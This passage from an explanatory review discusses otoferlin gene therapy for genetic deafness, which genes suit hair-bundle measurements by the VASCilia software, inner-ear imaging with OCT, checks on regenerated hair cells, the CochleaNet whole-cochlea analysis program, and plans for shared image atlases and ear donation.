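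WVBO-FM's *Children’s Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026) reported in August that Children's Wisconsin had treated two children, becoming the first US centre to give the approved treatment. Regeneron's *Otarmeni™ (lunsotogene parvec) Receives EMA Filing Acceptance for Genetic Hearing Loss* (2026) reported that the European Medicines Agency had accepted the company's application for accelerated review in May.

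The French company Sensorion stopped work on its own *OTOF* therapy in June and turned to another gene, *GJB2* (Jensen, *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*, 2026). France's regulator has since authorised a first trial of the *GJB2* therapy, with dosing planned for early 2027 (The Hearing Review, *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial*, 2026).

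The FDA cites about 50 cases of *OTOF* deafness per 3.6 million US births, so most people with hearing loss will need some other treatment.

### Matching the measurement to the gene

People with *OTOF* deafness generally have structurally intact hair cells, which is one reason the therapy can work years after birth. It is also why the shape of a bundle is a poor measure of success. A mouse could go from deaf to hearing without any change in its bundles. Bundle measurements fit other genes better:

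| Gene | What the fault affects | What bundle measurements could show after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *OTOF* | Signalling from inner hair cells to the nerve | Little, except whether the treatment damaged the bundles |
| *EPS8* | Growth of the stereocilia | Height, and the share of bundles repaired |
| *CDH23*, *PCDH15* | Tip links and the temporary links between young stereocilia | Direction and disorder; average height may already be close to normal |
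| *STRC* | Stereocilin, which outer hair cells need to amplify sound | Probably little about the attachment to the tectorial membrane |
| *GJB2* | Channels between supporting cells | Whether bundles survive, but not whether the channels work |

For the tip-link genes, average height would not show the uneven lengths of the stereocilia within each row. VASCilia cannot tell individual stereocilia apart, so it would have to detect a repair from the direction of the hair bundles or from its texture scores, once the scores have passed a test on separate animals.

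*STRC* is a more immediate target because it is the second most common genetic cause of hearing loss. In *Dual AAV gene therapy achieves recovery of hearing and auditory processing*, Iranfar, Bagur and colleagues (2026) also used a pair of viruses to restore hearing in mice without stereocilin. A hearing test and a stain for stereocilin would measure that repair more directly than bundle height would.

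Even for *OTOF*, bundle measurements could help check safety in animals. The FDA lists abnormal otoacoustic emissions, the sounds that outer hair cells produce, among the common adverse events in the Otarmeni trial. If a new virus or a higher dose made these emissions abnormal in mice, researchers could check the outer hair cells' bundles for measurable changes.

### Why VASCilia cannot examine a patient

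VASCilia works only on images of dissected, stained tissue, which researchers cannot take from a living patient. The cochlea is tiny, coiled, fragile and surrounded by dense bone. CT scans show mainly the bone and MRI can show the nerve, but neither shows individual cells, according to CDMRP, a medical research programme of the US Department of Defense.

Researchers are trying to get a closer view of the inner ear with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which builds a 3D image from reflected light, much as ultrasound does from sound. OCT needs no stain. A team at the University of Southern California used it during surgery on 19 patients, after removing part of the bone behind the ear, to measure fluid in the inner ear. Hearing Health Matters' *Low-Cost Imaging Tool Adapted for the Inner Ear* reported that patients with more endolymph, one of the inner ear's fluids, tended to have greater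 hearing loss.

The next aim is a "cochleoscope" for the clinic. In June 2026, *USC startup receives up to $3.7 million* (Lytal, 2026) announced an award from the US health research agency ARPA-H to AO Technologies, which USC's John Oghalai and Brian Applegate founded. They plan to spend four years refining the device. According to Hearing Health Matters' *USC Researchers Secure $3.7M Award to Advance Cochleoscope Development*, doctors might eventually use it to choose patients for new treatments and to follow their progress.

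Such a device would not supply images for VASCilia. In 2021 Iyer, Yin, Stankovic and Tearney reported a flexible OCT probe less than a millimetre wide that could show micrometre-scale detail in inner ears from cadavers, according to an abstract reproduced by Stanford Health Care. At that scale, a bundle would cover only about three image points, which might be enough to see whether hair cells are present but not to measure their bundles well. Researchers could still image an animal's ear with OCT, then dissect it and measure the bundles with VASCilia, to learn which OCT patterns go with bundle damage.

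### Checking regenerated hair cells

Researchers who try to replace dead hair cells need to know whether the new cells are mature. In mice, they have switched on the gene *Atoh1* in supporting cells, which then begin to turn into hair cells. But many of the new cells lacked fully formed bundles or nerve connections, according to National Geographic. Adding two more genes, *Gfi1* and *Pou4f3*, produced substantially more hair-cell-like cells. A count alone would overstate success if most of these cells still had poor bundles. VASCilia could add measurements of the bundles' height and direction.

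The program would need testing on this tissue first, because new cells may have irregular bundles or lie outside the usual four rows. If the mask network missed the least developed bundles, the average would overstate how developed the bundles are.

Early trials in people have given little or no benefit. The review *Hearing loss* describes two. One used a virus to deliver the human version of *Atoh1* to patients with severe or profound loss, and their hearing improved only slightly. In the other, doctors injected a drug through the eardrum to raise *Atoh1* activity. The injections appeared safe, but average hearing thresholds had not changed after 6 or 12 weeks. Researchers can't tell from such a result whether no new hair cells formed or they formed without working bundles, because they can't remove a patient's cochlea to inspect it. Animal studies can distinguish between these explanations.

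### CochleaNet and whole-cochlea imaging

The structures relevant to otoferlin therapy are the inner hair cells, the nerve cells and the synapses between them. *CochleaNet* (Roos, Meric Diniz and colleagues, 2025) presents a deep learning program that measures all three across a whole cochlea. The preprint appeared in November 2025, and the final article has since been published in *Molecular Therapy*, according to the University of Göttingen's publication record, which also links to the code.

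CochleaNet works on images from a light-sheet microscope. Researchers first make the whole cochlea transparent and label it, as Urata and colleagues did for their maps. The microscope shines a thin sheet of light through the sample from the side and photographs the whole lit plane at once, which is much faster than scanning point by point. *Isotropic, aberration-corrected light sheet microscopy for rapid high-resolution imaging of cleared tissue* describes one such microscope, which produced equally sharp images of a mouse cochlea in all three directions and allowed the researchers to count individual nerve fibres.

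CochleaNet uses images of this kind to reconstruct the cochlea and mark out the inner hair cells, the nerve cells that serve them (spiral ganglion neurons) and their synapses. It can also measure how strongly cells express the product of a gene therapy. Roos and colleagues trained it on detailed images of mouse cochleae, then applied it to gerbils and to less detailed mouse images from a commercial microscope. They checked its results against manual analysis, but their abstract gives no accuracy scores to compare with VASCilia's.

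Wang, Moser and Petit (2026), in *OTOF Gene Therapy*, describe the otoferlin treatment as a pathfinder for treating other kinds of genetic deafness. Moser also helped develop CochleaNet, which could show how many inner hair cells along the whole cochlea make otoferlin after an injection and whether they have kept their synapses.

In the *Eps8* experiment, the virus reached far more cells than it repaired, which shows why a laboratory might want both programs. CochleaNet can measure how many cells make the protein after gene therapy, and VASCilia could measure how many bundles the therapy repaired. Researchers need a better virus or a better injection if few cells make the protein, but earlier treatment may help more if most cells make it and the bundles stay short.

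Using CochleaNet and VASCilia on the same ear would be awkward, because CochleaNet needs an intact, transparent cochlea and VASCilia needs close-up images of dissected strips. Jeng and colleagues injected only one ear per mouse, so the other ear could not be used in its place. The simplest solution would be to divide the treated animals between the two methods, which would require more animals.

### Use by other laboratories

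No published study by an independent group is known to have used VASCilia. A PubMed search found only the paper by Kassim and colleagues and its preprint. The search could have missed studies that mention VASCilia only in their methods, and it would not show laboratories that use it but have not yet published.

The final paper was less than a year old in December 2026, and an experiment on mice can easily take longer than that. But the code had been public since June 2024, so other groups had about two and a half years to try it. Kassim's group ran and reported the trials on other laboratories' images, so those trials do not count as independent use. An independent group would be more likely to discover how much correction the program needs on unfamiliar tissue, and whether a biologist can install and run it without the developers' help.

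### The planned atlas and general model

The atlas and the general model that Kassim and colleagues hope to build from shared images were still proposals in the 2026 paper. The researchers want the model to work across species, stains and magnifications.

An atlas would need far more images than the 77 stacks used to build the released network. Covering three regions of the cochlea at five ages, with three animals at each age, would take 45 stacks for a single strain and stain. Ten mutant lines would add 450 more. If volunteers correcting VASCilia's masks repeatedly missed the same small errors, the atlas would contain those errors.

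Independent groups supplied the samples for *Large-scale annotated dataset for cochlear hair cell detection and classification*, which shows that hearing laboratories will share images on a large scale. The dataset's labels are designed for counting cells, so annotators would still have to outline the bundles in 3D to train VASCilia, and they could do this only where the original stacks were sharp enough.

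Human tissue is the hardest to get. A project called EarBase plans to register people who agree to donate their inner ears after death, process the tissue in a national network of laboratories, and share the data through a central database. Cohen described the plan in *Unlocking the Inner Ear* in June 2026. USC and the National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders are among the partners. EarBase has no announced connection with VASCilia, but it could provide the human images missing from VASCilia's training set if the laboratories take 3D images of the bundles at high enough magnification.
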